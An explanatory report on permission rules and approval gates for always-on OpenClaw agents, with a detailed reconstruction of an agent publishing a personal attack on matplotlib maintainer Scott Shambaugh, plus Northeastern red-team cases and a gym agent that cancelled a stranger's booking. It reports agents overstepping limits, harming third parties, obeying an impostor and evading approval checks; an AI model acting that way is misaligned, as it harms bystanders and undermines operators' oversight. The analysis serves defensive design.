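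The new rule is also harder to enforce with software. A program can often detect from a tool call that something is about to leave the machine. To determine whether Ines asked for it, the program would have to interpret her messages and files, which the model was already doing.

The template is only a starting point. An agent set up in February presumably still has the February rule unless somebody has changed it, and some operators write their own rules. *Matt's Markdown Files* (mberman84, 2026), for example, is a published set of workspace files that require approval before the agent sends emails, tweets or posts anything else in public.

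### What the agent may still do unasked

Both versions of the template list "commit and push your own changes" among the things an agent can do without asking. Committing saves a version of some files in git, and pushing sends the saved versions to another copy, often on GitHub. Pushing to a private backup of the workspace is harmless and probably wise, but pushing to a public repository publishes the agent's code and commit messages. Neither version distinguishes between the two. In the early file, the permission to push seemed to conflict with the rule about anything leaving the machine, and a model could reasonably have followed the permission because it was more specific.

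Opening a pull request isn't on the list, so on a strict reading the agent should ask first. But once an agent has pushed a branch to its own copy of a project, it can propose the change to strangers with a single command.

Group chats have separate rules. In July, the template described the agent as a participant in the group, not its operator's voice or proxy. By November, the agent was to take part "as yourself by default" and speak for the user when asked. In both versions, it may speak without being asked when it can add something, make a fitting joke, or correct important misinformation. If Ines added her agent to a booksellers' group chat, the rules would let it correct a colleague about a publisher's returns policy in front of forty people, but it would need permission to send the same correction to the newsletter.

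The template also includes social mentions in the agent's routine checks. Reading them isn't a public act, but it puts strangers' remarks about Ines or the agent into the agent's context during a turn when it may be able to reply.

OpenClaw offered a second ready-made file, *Default AGENTS.md*. In July it contained a list of skills for a personal assistant, a reminder that "You're not the user's voice", and advice to be careful in public channels, but no rule about asking before posting. The setup instructions have the operator copy it over the standard AGENTS.md, so an operator who wanted the list of skills lost the standard file's ask-first rule. A similar line in July's SOUL.md would have been the only one left.

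### Why a written rule may fail

A written permission rule takes up a few lines of an input that can run to tens of thousands of characters, and nothing marks those lines as more binding than the rest. Anthropic says that written instructions to its coding agent, Claude Code, "shape what Claude tries to do", but that only the permission settings, which the software enforces, change what it can do.

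Later instructions can also override earlier ones, and operators often give them without noticing. Suppose the agent has asked Ines about three supplier emails in one afternoon, and she answers the third question with "just handle it". She means only that email, but the model may treat her answer as covering all supplier emails, or everything. The operator of the matplotlib agent went further and gave it replies such as "dont ask me".

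The agent may then write the exception down. OpenClaw's template instructs it to update AGENTS.md when it learns a lesson, and to record the user's preferences in USER.md as directives beginning with words like "Always" or "Never". A conscientious agent could turn "just handle it" into "Never ask Ines about supplier email", and that line would remain in the file after the conversation ended. In October, the template still required a date and a status for each directive. By late November, OpenClaw had dropped both, and the file had a 4,000-character budget. Without them, Ines would find it harder to work out which conversation the line came from.

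All of this can happen without anyone attacking the agent or disobeying an instruction. Models also sometimes ignore instructions to ask first. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, quotes a user who had told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and found it deleting the contents of an inbox anyway.

However, agents sometimes follow a written rule without an enforced check. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* reports on AutoGPT, an open-source agent project that receives many contributions written by agents. The maintainers announced that they would automatically close any pull request that didn't follow their template, and built software to do it. They didn't need to run it, because the agents were already following the template. Human contributors sometimes needed more leeway.

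This is a success for a written rule, but the rule is easier to follow than the one OpenClaw needs. An agent can check its pull request against a template, and following the template helps it finish the task. Asking before posting interrupts the task, and the agent first has to recognize that the rule applies.

A strongly worded rule can also block legitimate actions. When Wang and colleagues tested the instruction to wait for approval on file edits, it also blocked most of the legitimate edits. A rule to "always ask" would probably have a similar effect on public posts.

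### Apache's alternative: the agent drafts, a person publishes

The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts several hundred open-source projects, has suggested a rule that applies regardless of what anyone requested. Its *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)* offers projects a passage headed "Do not publish", under which the agent writes to a branch or a drafts folder and doesn't post, merge or push to a release channel. If a task requires sending something, the agent writes the text and tells the user that a person must send it. A named person then posts or merges the work, even if the agent has permission to. The foundation marks the page as a draft under review, not yet its guidance.

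This AGENTS.md sits in a project's repository and applies to any coding agent that works there, including agents run by strangers. It is separate from the file of the same name in an OpenClaw workspace. An OpenClaw agent working in the repository might therefore read both its operator's file, which allows requested posts, and the project's file, which forbids all of them.

The motive for Apache's rule is partly legal. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required publishers to label AI-generated text meant to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed it and a named person takes editorial responsibility. Apache's rule requires both. The foundation acknowledges on the page that the wording achieves nothing by itself. A project that merges its agents' work unread "has the wording but not the substance", and the foundation advises projects to delete any rule they don't intend to follow.

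The page is less careful about the agent's role. It says "Telling the human to review does not stop the agent posting" and "Telling the agent not to post does." The second claim is too strong, because an instruction not to post is still text in a context window and can fail in most of the ways OpenClaw's rule can. The instruction does remove the hardest judgment, since the agent no longer has to work out whether a standing instruction amounts to a request. The agent only has to recognize what counts as publishing, and the draft settles one borderline case by stating that a triage label doesn't.

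Magpie, another Apache project, implements the same idea in a set of agent skills and tools for open-source maintainers. Apache Magpie's *Principles of agentic interaction for open-source maintainers* (2026), first drafted in May, sets out how these skills and tools should behave. Its heading for outgoing messages is "Drafts, never sends". The agent saves an email in the drafts folder, and the maintainer opens it in an ordinary mail program, reads it and presses Send. For a pull request, the agent opens GitHub's form in the browser with the text filled in, and the maintainer clicks the button.

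Magpie requires that the drafting tool have no send action, so the model can't use it to send an email. This partly solves the problem that Gmail's permission to manage drafts also includes permission to send. The saved login still allows sending, so an agent that could read it and run its own commands might get around the tool. Magpie therefore also forbids the agent to read credential files and runs it in a sandbox.

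### How an approval gate works

An approval gate acts after the model requests a tool and before the software runs it. Suppose Ines has set OpenClaw to ask before running unfamiliar commands, and her agent handles email through gog, a command-line tool for Google's services. If the model requests the command to email the newsletter's editor, nothing is sent until the software runs that command.

The gateway compares the command with Ines's policy. The command isn't on her list of allowed commands, so the gateway holds it and issues an approval request while the agent's turn waits. The request appears in OpenClaw's web interface, in its phone and desktop apps or, if she has set this up, in a chat app such as Telegram. It shows the command and the folder and machine where it would run.

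Ines can allow the command once, allow it always, or refuse. If she allows it, the software checks that the command hasn't changed and that her policy still permits it, then runs it and passes the result to the model. If she refuses, the model receives a denied result and can continue with its other work. If she doesn't answer in time, or there is nowhere to show the request, the default is to refuse, according to the late November edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*.

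Neither SOUL.md nor anything the model says can change this check. OpenClaw has also closed several of the more mechanical ways around it. When a command runs a script, OpenClaw tries to tie the approval to the script's exact contents, and refuses to run the script if the file changes after Ines approves it. On a Mac, it also keeps the approval panel out of the screenshots its own tool takes for the agent, and blocks the agent's simulated keystrokes and mouse clicks while a request is pending. Otherwise an agent with control of the screen might press the approval button itself. These protections don't cover browser automation or other companies' control software, and OpenClaw describes them as hardening, not an isolation boundary.

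What the person sees matters as much as whether the agent can bypass the approval check. A command that posts a GitHub comment can take its text from a file, so the approval request may show the file name but not the comment. Ines could then approve an insult without reading it. Magpie's principles require its own tools to show the maintainer the finished text as readers will see it, not a plan such as "post a review with four comments".

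### What OpenClaw's approvals cover

OpenClaw's approvals apply to commands that the agent runs on a real machine, either the gateway's or another device the operator has connected. The operator chooses one of five modes:

| Mode | What happens to a command |
|---|---|
| deny | The software blocks it |
| allowlist | It runs if it is on the list, and otherwise the software blocks it |
| ask | It runs if it is on the list, and otherwise a person decides |
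| auto | It runs if it is on the list, and otherwise a second model reviews it and may ask a person |
| full | It runs |

The default is full mode, which OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* in May called "YOLO" mode and described as the normal behavior unless the operator tightened it. The May settings also let commands run when a prompt was needed and nobody could answer. By November, the fallback was to refuse them. This is a sensible correction, but it helps only operators who have turned prompts on, because full mode normally doesn't prompt.

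An agent can publish without running a command, by sending a message through the gateway's connection to WhatsApp or clicking "Post" in a browser where its operator has logged in to X. Command approvals don't apply to the messaging and browser tools it uses for this. The operator can remove these tools with a tool policy, in which a ban always overrides a permission. In a May beta, OpenClaw (2026) added finer limits on which actions an agent may take with its messaging tool.

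Tool policies also have a gap because, as OpenClaw's *Policy as code* explains, they filter tools by name and not by what the tools do. In the page's example, an operator bans the file-writing tool but allows shell commands, which can also write files. Similarly, if Ines bans the messaging tool but leaves the shell available, her agent can still send email with gog.

Neither control can distinguish a public post from other actions on its own. The approval system treats `gh issue view` and `gh issue comment` as two commands that start with the same program. OpenClaw has an "external-post" label for approval requests, which shows the destination and whether the post is public, and another label for messages, which shows the number of recipients and whether they are outside the organization. The labels are only for display and don't affect what needs approval. They appear only if the component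 making the request supplies them, because OpenClaw doesn't infer them from the command or the text.

An operator who knows the commands can separate reading from posting herself. OpenClaw lets her add a pattern to an entry on the allowed list, so that gh runs freely when its arguments begin with `issue view` or `pr list` and needs approval for anything else. She has to leave out any plain entry for gh, because it would allow the commands that the pattern excludes. She also has to keep general-purpose programs such as Python off the list, because a short script can post a comment too. This would work, but it takes an afternoon and some knowledge of GitHub's tool, and few people who installed an agent to save time are likely to do it.

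### Letting a second model decide

Auto mode is OpenClaw's main answer to the complaint that approval prompts are a nuisance. *Safer Than YOLO*, the post that introduced it, calls ask mode "noisy for busy agents". In auto mode, a command that isn't on the allowed list goes to a reviewer, which is a separate call to a language model. At first, the reviewer could approve only a single run of a low-risk command, and anything riskier or unclear went to a person. By November, it could also approve medium-risk commands and refuse a command with a reason. OpenClaw decided not to make auto mode the default at launch, though its *Permission modes* recommends it for coding agents.

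This seems a good compromise for damage to the operator's machine, because a reviewer can see that a command deletes a folder. It is less able to judge a post. According to OpenClaw, the reviewer receives the command and its arguments, the folder, the names of environment variables, the machine, and an automatic analysis of the command. The list doesn't include the conversation, so the reviewer has no good way to know whether Ines asked for the comment, which is what the written rule now depends on. The reviewer may also rate a polite comment on a stranger's project as low-risk, since it breaks nothing.

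### When nobody is awake

Always-on agents do much of their work while their operators are asleep, and an approval step that needs a person will stop them. When an agent runs through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the operator's own machine, OpenClaw's default is never to ask for approval. *Codex approval and sandbox modes* explains that this lets heartbeats proceed without prompts "that nobody is around to answer". By this reasoning, the agent shouldn't have to check with Ines during the hours when she is least able to notice a bad email.

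If a scheduled job uses approvals, OpenClaw sends its request only to the web interface, the apps and similar programs. The job waits if at least one of these programs is connected; otherwise OpenClaw refuses the request immediately and records why. It never sends these requests to chat channels, where the same request would appear again at every run.

Choosing "Always allow" for a job creates a standing grant for that exact command in that exact job. If the command changes by even one character, Ines gets a new prompt. The grant lasts until she revokes it, unless she has set an expiry. This suits a nightly backup, which runs the same command every time. It doesn't suit a job that writes to people, because the words change each night. If the text is in the command, the job has to ask every time, which is roughly as strict as it should be.

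Magpie's principles rule out standing approval altogether, along with countdowns such as "will apply in 10 seconds unless cancelled" and drafts that are sent automatically after a few hours. In each case, the action would go ahead without anyone having looked at it.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts, nearly all of them harmless, tend to stop reading them. This approval fatigue is the most serious objection to gates, because a tired operator who clicks "Allow" forty times a day is still interrupted each time but gets little protection. OpenClaw offers no figures on how many prompts its users get or how often they approve without reading. Magpie plans to judge its own tools partly by reviewers' workload and the tone of discussions, but the principles include no results.

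In Magpie's hypothetical example, a skill sorts 200 pull requests in ten minutes, and a maintainer must confirm each of the 200 changes. To keep pace with the skill, the maintainer would have to make a decision every three seconds. At 30 seconds each, the confirmations would take an hour and 40 minutes, and most of the time the agent saved would be lost. Magpie does let maintainers approve a whole list with one keystroke, as long as every item has appeared on the screen. This spares them 200 separate confirmations, but it also lets them approve all 200 changes without reading any.

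The best reply is to ask less often, and only before the agent sends or publishes something. OpenClaw's ask mode is a poor test of this approach because it prompts for any unfamiliar command, and an agent may run dozens of commands for every email it sends. A check that covered only outgoing messages would prompt Ines perhaps three times on a busy day, and she would probably read each prompt.

Magpie makes one exception to its rule on similar grounds. A project can let the agent merge certain trivial changes by itself, such as formatting fixes and repaired links. The project must first have run the tools with human confirmation for at least two release cycles and found that contributors are better off. Every automatic change must also be easy to reverse, so the exception could not cover an email to a stranger.

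### Draft queues and gates for new contacts

A draft queue avoids most of the problems an approval gate causes when nobody is available to answer. A gate stops the agent mid-turn until someone responds, while a queue lets it save the email as a draft and continue working. Ines reads five drafts over breakfast, sends three, corrects one and deletes the letter to the newsletter. She loses little by the delay, since nobody at the distributor would have read an email at 2:30 a.m.

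The queue is a bigger drawback when timing matters. If a customer asks on Sunday to reserve the last copy of a book, a draft that waits until Monday is no better than having no agent. Drafts can also become outdated if the distributor writes again before Ines gets to the first reply. Because the agent can't send messages itself, a task that takes four exchanges with the printer takes four mornings. For some operators, this will defeat the purpose of having the agent.

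They might accept a gate that applies only to first contact. The software would compare each recipient with the people Ines has written to before, let the agent answer those people freely, and hold anything addressed to someone new. Ordinary code can check whether a recipient is new, but not what Ines requested. In her case, the gate would have let through the reply to the distributor and stopped the correction to the newsletter. It would also have stopped the summary that went to thirty people on the book-fair thread if at least one of them was someone she had never written to.

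OpenClaw's command approvals have no such rule because they match programs and arguments, not recipients. The display label for messages already has room for most of the information, though. An operator with some programming skill could write a small sending script that checks the address book and make it the only way the agent can send email.

A first-contact gate doesn't prevent bad behavior toward people the agent already knows. It would have allowed every repeated reply from the Northeastern agent that kept answering messages it had already answered, and it would also allow a fourth reminder to the printer. The gate works better for private messages than for public posts, because anyone can read a GitHub comment or a post on X, so there is no recipient list to check. For public posts, the gate would have to cover every post or, more leniently, the first one in each project or forum.

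All of these checks leave the decision to the operator. They prevent surprises for her but protect other people only as far as she cares about them. Ines would have stopped the accusation of plagiarism. But an operator who has told the agent not to ask can also set the approvals to full, and the people who receive the agent's messages have no say in either setting.

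## The matplotlib case, step by step

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had turned down its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that gets about 130 million downloads a month. The agent's operator had told it not to ask before acting. The incident is unusually well documented, because GitHub keeps a dated record of what the agent did there, and Shambaugh, the agent and eventually the operator all wrote about it. But the operator is anonymous, and much of what is known about the agent's instructions depends on their word.

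### From pull request to apology

On the evening of Tuesday 10 February, the agent's GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, began a long run of activity. Within eight hours, the agent opened a pull request to matplotlib to address an open issue that proposed a faster way to combine arrays of numbers. According to the agent's own log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), it found three places where the change was safe and measured a drop in running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%.

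Shambaugh closed the request. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of Shambaugh's four posts under that title, explains that matplotlib requires a human in the loop who can show they understand any new code. The maintainers had also set this issue aside for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than the fix would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile and machine-dependent to merge, whoever had submitted it.

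The agent then used the gh tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and search for issues and pull requests he had written. It found at least seven performance improvements that matplotlib had accepted from him. One was a 25% speedup, which the agent compared with its own 36% speedup to accuse him of hypocrisy.

The resulting post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", was about 1,100 words long. It described the rejection as prejudice and attributed it to Shambaugh's insecurity and wish to protect a "little fiefdom". It used personal information from elsewhere on the web to argue that he was "better than this", and according to Shambaugh it also presented invented details as fact.

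The agent published the post early on Wednesday 11 February, eight hours into its run, and linked to it in a comment on the closed pull request. The comment ended "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (Willison, 2026). The first version of the comment had a broken link, so the agent deleted it and posted the comment again.

According to the agent, only two hours had passed since it submitted the code. It also published its log, which describes the attack under the heading "Counterattack". The next steps listed in the log include watching whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down" and documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

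The agent then apologized, but the attack stayed online. The website CoClaw dates the apology to the same Wednesday, and Willison mentioned it on Thursday. In "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned", the agent wrote "I crossed a line in my response". In a passage that the blogger DeepakNess quotes, it also promised to do better "about reading project policies before contributing".

The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, until the morning of Friday 13 February. Shambaugh reconstructed this activity from GitHub data using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had sent him. After that run, the agent kept proposing changes to other projects and blogging about them.

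As the story spread, about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its blog rather than to his own account of events or the GitHub discussion. Ars Technica published an article about the incident with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew it. This is a reason for caution when reconstructing the case from press reports.

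The operator came forward about six days after the attack, which would be around 17 February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator didn't explain why they kept the agent running for those six days. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and the account stopped posting on GitHub. An undated forum post, *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun*, reports that the attack is no longer online.

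### What the operator had set up

In the account that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's one broad job was to find bugs in open-source scientific projects, fix them and open pull requests. It ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's data but not Shambaugh. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. As a result, outsiders can't tell which model wrote the attack.

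Each step in the incident corresponds to something in this setup:

| What the agent did | What made it possible |
|---|---|
| Found the issue and opened a pull request | Cron reminders to look for repositories and propose fixes, which the agent created and managed itself |
| Learned that Shambaugh had closed it | Probably a cron reminder to check GitHub mentions |
| Researched Shambaugh | The gh tool and access to the web |
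| Wrote about him | A standing instruction to blog often, and the persona in SOUL.md |
| Published the post | A GitHub login that could update its website |
| Linked to the post on the pull request | The same login, and an instruction to respond to issues |

People are most likely to overlook the blog in this setup. The operator told the agent to create a website and write frequently about its work, possible improvements and its dealings with people on GitHub. He or she did this for convenience: "This way I could just read what it was doing". The agent's progress reports were therefore public. If a publisher is rude to Ines's agent, she gets a Telegram message about it, whereas the nearest equivalent for this agent was a public web page that named the other person.

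The operator's private messages were typically short, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment or mention, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". So the agent brought at least some of these exchanges to its operator, who discouraged it from asking. As with Ines's "just handle it", a model could easily apply such an answer to the next comment too.

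The most reasonable reading is that the operator's instructions covered a post about the rejection, but not this attack. The operator had asked for posts about the agent's engagement on GitHub, which would include a closed pull request. A reply in the discussion was covered too. But no instruction in the operator's account covers searching through a volunteer's history to discredit him, and SOUL.md contained a rule against being "an asshole". The operator says they didn't review the post before it went out, so the agent could exceed its instructions without any check.

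The publishing method may have made this easier. The agent's website ran on GitHub Pages, which turns a repository's files into a public site, so the agent published the attack with `git push`. If the agent still had the default AGENTS.md of early 2026, its permission to push its own changes allowed this, but the rule about public posts forbade it.

After posting its link, the agent messaged its operator about the negative response. The operator says they replied only "you should act more professional". That instruction may have led to the apology, but it isn't clear which came first.

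### Its SOUL.md and the default

The operator published the agent's persona file, and Shambaugh copied it in full. The table compares it with OpenClaw's default. The default's wording on public acts comes from the July version, so the file this agent started with may have differed slightly.

| Subject | Default SOUL.md | MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone" | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
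| Opinions | Have them | Have strong ones and stop hedging |
| Opposition | No rule | "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" |
| Speech | No rule | "Champion Free Speech" |
| Public acts | Take care, and ask when in doubt | No rule |
| Limits | Several, including on private information and group chats | Don't be an asshole or leak private information; "Everything else is fair game" |
| Changing the file | Allowed, but tell the user | The same |

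The missing rule about public acts probably matters as much as anything the file added. Without that rule, a public post counts as "fair game" if it leaks nothing and seems justified to the model.

Maintainers close pull requests every day for dull reasons. The line about bullying also primes the model to expect that humans may try to intimidate it. Combined with the lines that it is a programming god and mustn't stand down, this gives it some encouragement to treat a routine refusal as an attack, as it did in its blog post.

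But the persona doesn't explain everything, because the agent broke several of its rules. The file requires brevity, with a single sentence where one will do, but the agent wrote 1,100 words. The attack also broke the rule of "charm over cruelty". One reader of Shambaugh's blog described it as a generic call-out post adapted to the situation. This seems plausible, since language models learn from a web that contains many such posts. The persona may only have made that kind of writing more likely.

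Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mostly for how ordinary it is. It contains no instruction to harm anyone and none of the tricks for getting around a model's safety training, such as elaborate role-play or strings of odd characters. Many operators would probably have read it as a joke about a foul-mouthed programmer.

Parts of it also closely resemble the "Molty prompt" in OpenClaw's persona guide, which tells the agent to delete any rule that could appear in an employee handbook. The guide dates from May, three months after the incident, so it can't be the direct source. An earlier copy of the prompt might be the source, which would explain both the new tone and the missing caution about acting in public, but this is a guess based on the resemblance.

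### How much the agent did alone

Shambaugh sets out three explanations and puts odds on them.

Shambaugh puts the probability at 75% that the agent acted autonomously, meaning that the operator didn't request, review or approve the attack. The agent already had a blog and a history of GitHub activity. It worked day and night for 59 hours, and it produced its research and long posts faster than a person could have by hand. The posts read like machine writing, while the operator's statement wanders and has spelling mistakes. Shambaugh also found that the apostrophes are curly in the operator's statement and straight in the agent's posts. He adds that the agent apologized and attacked nobody else, which is odd behavior for a troll, and that the operator denies directing it.

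Shambaugh thinks there is a 20% chance that the operator told the agent to write the attack, or saw it coming and approved it. The operator could message the agent throughout the 59 hours and could upload to the blog. They waited six days, then apologized half-heartedly and anonymously. They may have wanted attention or enjoyed the fight. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story took off. If that was the operator, money could have been a motive, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists with no connection to the agent more likely created it.

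The remaining 5% covers the possibility that a person posed as an agent and either wrote the post themselves or manually prompted a chatbot to write it. No attack of this kind had happened before, and Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. That estimate is for a different site, and it isn't clear whether it includes people who only prompted their agents.

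The evidence against a person posing as an agent is strong. The log adds to it because it includes small technical failures, such as a missing path to the gh tool, that someone inventing a story would be less likely to include. But most of this evidence does little to show whether the agent acted on its own or was directed. A scheduled agent would have run for 59 hours, written at machine speed and used straight apostrophes whether or not its operator had told it to hit back on Tuesday night. The operator's denial, the apology, the lack of further attacks and some of the agent's remarks make it more likely that the agent acted on its own. However, odds of nearly four to one over a directed attack depend heavily on believing an anonymous operator who has a reason to play down their part.

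Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but noted that it is "trivial to prompt your bot" into doing such things. Another reader of Shambaugh's blog doubted that the agent had acted alone because the attack differed so much in tone from its other posts. She suggested that the operator had been role-playing through the agent and had taken the rejection personally, which the public record does not rule out.

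It is also unclear who made the persona combative. Shambaugh considers two possibilities, that the operator wrote SOUL.md much as it stands or that the agent drifted there by editing itself, and thinks the truth is somewhere in between. Mistakes such as "Your a" and "ammendment" suggest a person. The smoother lines look like a model's work, but they could equally have come from a prompt that somebody pasted in. The operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" appeared or changed. They also say the agent spent time on Moltbook early on, and PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that Shambaugh found an account there. Without dated versions of SOUL.md, this case can't serve as a documented example of personality drift, although Wilson and colleagues treated it as one.

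Several other points can't be checked because outsiders have the agent's GitHub activity but not its session transcripts, its scheduled jobs or the operator's messages. The agent published a copy of SOUL.md that matches the operator's apart from some missing lines at the end, but the operator could upload to the same blog, so the two copies aren't independent.

In Shambaugh's copy of the operator's denial, one sentence reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Read literally, it admits involvement, but the operator almost certainly left out a "not", since the sentences before and after it deny involvement.

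The agent's own account doesn't help much. In a later GitHub comment, it wrote that its operator had told it, only after the incident, to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". The operator remembers a different, shorter instruction. Shambaugh advises against relying on the comment, which also implied that the agent had deployed itself.

The operator bears most of the blame even if they didn't order the attack. They gave the agent a public platform, told it not to ask, and left it running after they heard about the trouble. They behaved worse if they also wanted the attack, but Shambaugh had the same post to deal with either way.

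### Which change would have stopped it

The operator could have changed any one of four things. The answers below are inferences from how the software works, not evidence, because nobody can repeat the events of that Tuesday night. They also depend on which explanation is true.

| Change | If the agent acted alone | If the operator directed it |
|---|---|---|
| No schedule | Attack less likely | Little difference |
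| Default persona | Attack less likely | Little difference |
| No login that can publish | Chain broken | The operator would have had to post it |
| A draft queue enforced by software | Chain broken, unless the operator released the post | No difference |

Turning off the heartbeat alone would have changed little, because the agent had its own cron reminders. To stop the agent from running on a schedule, the operator would also have had to remove those reminders and the agent's access to the scheduler. The agent would then have run only when the operator wrote to it, and it probably wouldn't have found matplotlib's issue that night.

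But a message such as "find something to fix" could have started a turn that ended in the same pull request. The operator's next "any blog updates?" message could have started another, in which the agent found the rejection and wrote about it. The attack took about two hours of work, and a single turn can last longer than that. Without a schedule there would have been fewer turns, and so fewer chances for something to go wrong. The operator would also have been at the keyboard when each turn began, though this operator seems to have had little interest in the details.

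**Default persona.** OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md contains a reminder to be careful in public and no warning about humans who bully the agent. Using it should have helped, but it is hard to estimate how much, because the operator's "dont ask me" would still have been in the conversation, contradicting the reminder. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh thought the default might be enough to produce the attack, because a model instructed to be helpful, opinionated and resourceful could answer a rejection with an indignant post. The default also includes an invitation to rewrite the file, so an agent that starts with it may later change it.

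This is the one counterfactual researchers could test fairly directly. They could close the same pull request a few hundred times on a private copy of GitHub, with each persona and several models, and count the attacks. The result would be approximate because the original transcript and the exact models are missing.

Without any GitHub login, the agent couldn't have opened the pull request that Shambaugh closed. It also couldn't have commented or updated its website. Withholding a login would certainly have prevented the incident, but it would also have ruled out the whole project, since the operator wanted an agent that proposed changes to strangers' code.

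A ban on the blog alone would have been less reliable. If the operator had never set up the blog but had left the agent its GitHub login, the agent could still have posted the whole attack in a comment on the pull request or in a new public repository. GitHub doesn't offer a login that can propose code to any public project but can't comment there. Removing only the blog would probably have reduced the attack's audience, because commenters who saw only the blog were the most likely to side with the agent.

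A draft queue, which holds every public post until a person releases it, would have stopped the agent from publishing the attack on its own. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog who was building a rival agent made this argument, and it is correct about the agent. The queue would have had to cover `git push`, which the agent used to publish its blog, as well as comments.

The operator set up a public blog to avoid getting messages, so they might not have read a queue of drafts very carefully. They might have stopped at a title with a stranger's name in it, or they might have released the whole batch unread, in which case the queue would have changed only who was responsible.

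A more lenient gate that checks only the agent's first post in each project would have failed here, even with an attentive operator. The agent's first post to matplotlib was a harmless pull request, which the operator would have approved. Its later comment linking to the attack would then have gone through unchecked.

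## Other recorded cases and how common they are

The attack on Shambaugh is the best-documented public act by an always-on agent, but others are on record. In most of them, people had requested more of what the agent did than the headlines suggested.

### What the Northeastern agents sent and posted

The largest set of cases comes from the Northeastern study, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents fail. Shapira and colleagues gave the agents unrestricted command-line access and let strangers message them directly on Discord. These settings were looser than OpenClaw's security guidance recommends. People started most of what the agents did.

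At the start of the evaluation, the researchers told the agents to email greetings to lab members. The cold emails that Bau Lab's website describes Mira sending were almost certainly these greetings, since in both accounts the emails went to the same people at the start of Mira's work. Mira was therefore asked to send them, though apparently not told when to stop.

Ash's posts on Moltbook are harder to classify. Natalie Shapira, who wasn't Ash's operator, had asked it to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own email setup after she had twice approved doing so. The next day its operator, Chris, asked it to summarize the previous day and post about it. Ash published a long account on Moltbook under the theme "Nuclear options work". Chris had asked for a post but presumably didn't expect it to disclose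 that a secret existed.

Elsewhere, Shapira and colleagues write that Ash "autonomously posted" a document on Discord and Moltbook naming six researchers without their consent, and they trace it to the same episode. There were probably two posts, which would explain the apparent contradiction. The document described Ash's first week of sending emails, not the deleted password. According to the labels on the study's chat logs, one of the named researchers complained on 5 and 6 February, and the email setup was wiped on 7 February. If those dates are right, Chris's request explains only the later post.

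The earlier case may still have involved some instruction. The agents were documenting their greetings on the shared Discord server, so their instructions could have covered a write-up there. Publishing the names on Moltbook as well is closer to acting without instruction.

An agent from outside the lab then put Ash on its list of "arrests" for credential theft. This accused Ash, and indirectly the people who ran it, but nobody can assess the accusation without knowing who operated the other agent or what its files contained.

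The most alarming message went out on 19 February, after the two weeks had ended. Shapira contacted Ash in a new private channel, using Chris's display name, and said that someone called Haman Harasha was trying to harm him and all Jews. (Haman is the villain of the biblical Book of Esther.) She told Ash to warn all its email contacts and get other agents to write about it on Moltbook. Ash emailed its whole mailing list and others, and within minutes several participants were asking her about it. Only an unrelated suspension kept Ash from posting the accusation on Moltbook. Ash was following an impostor's request, and Chris himself had not asked it to send the emails.

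The agents didn't accept every such request. Another researcher tried to have an agent publish a fake system alert on Moltbook, with encoded instructions for any agents that read it. The agent decoded the text, identified it as an attempt to steal data, and refused.

The clearest uninstructed act in the study was Flux's, and it was fairly harmless. A researcher had asked Ash to compare notes with Flux on Discord. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and, without being asked, began posting its source code publicly so that the two could compare. The confusion lasted about six minutes.

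### The gym waitlist

The best-known case after matplotlib involved a request from the operator and a result he didn't want. ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, reported it on 10 August 2026, relying on chat logs and screenshots he had supplied, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026). (The Hacker News is a security news site, unrelated to the forum Hacker News.)

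Andrew Bird, a software developer, asked his OpenClaw agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to book him a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't enforce the gym's limit on advance bookings, and booked sessions months beyond it. Bird was also fourth on the waitlist for a class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent found that the system would let it cancel other people's places, and cancelled the place of the first person on the list, which moved Bird up to third. Bird asked it to undo the change, but it couldn't.

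News reports differ on the order of events. In TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026), Bird asks about the waitlist and the agent then removes the other member. In The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent has already removed the member when Bird asks. The agent's own message, that it had "tested this" on the first person in line, is consistent with both versions.

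The order of events affects how strange the agent's behavior looks, but probably not the grade. If Bird had already asked, the agent used unacceptable means to get something he wanted. If he hadn't, it canceled a stranger's place merely to see whether it could. Asking whether something is possible isn't an instruction to do it, and Bird's question wouldn't ordinarily be understood to include taking someone else's place. The agent therefore removed the stranger without being instructed to, even though doing so served Bird's goal.

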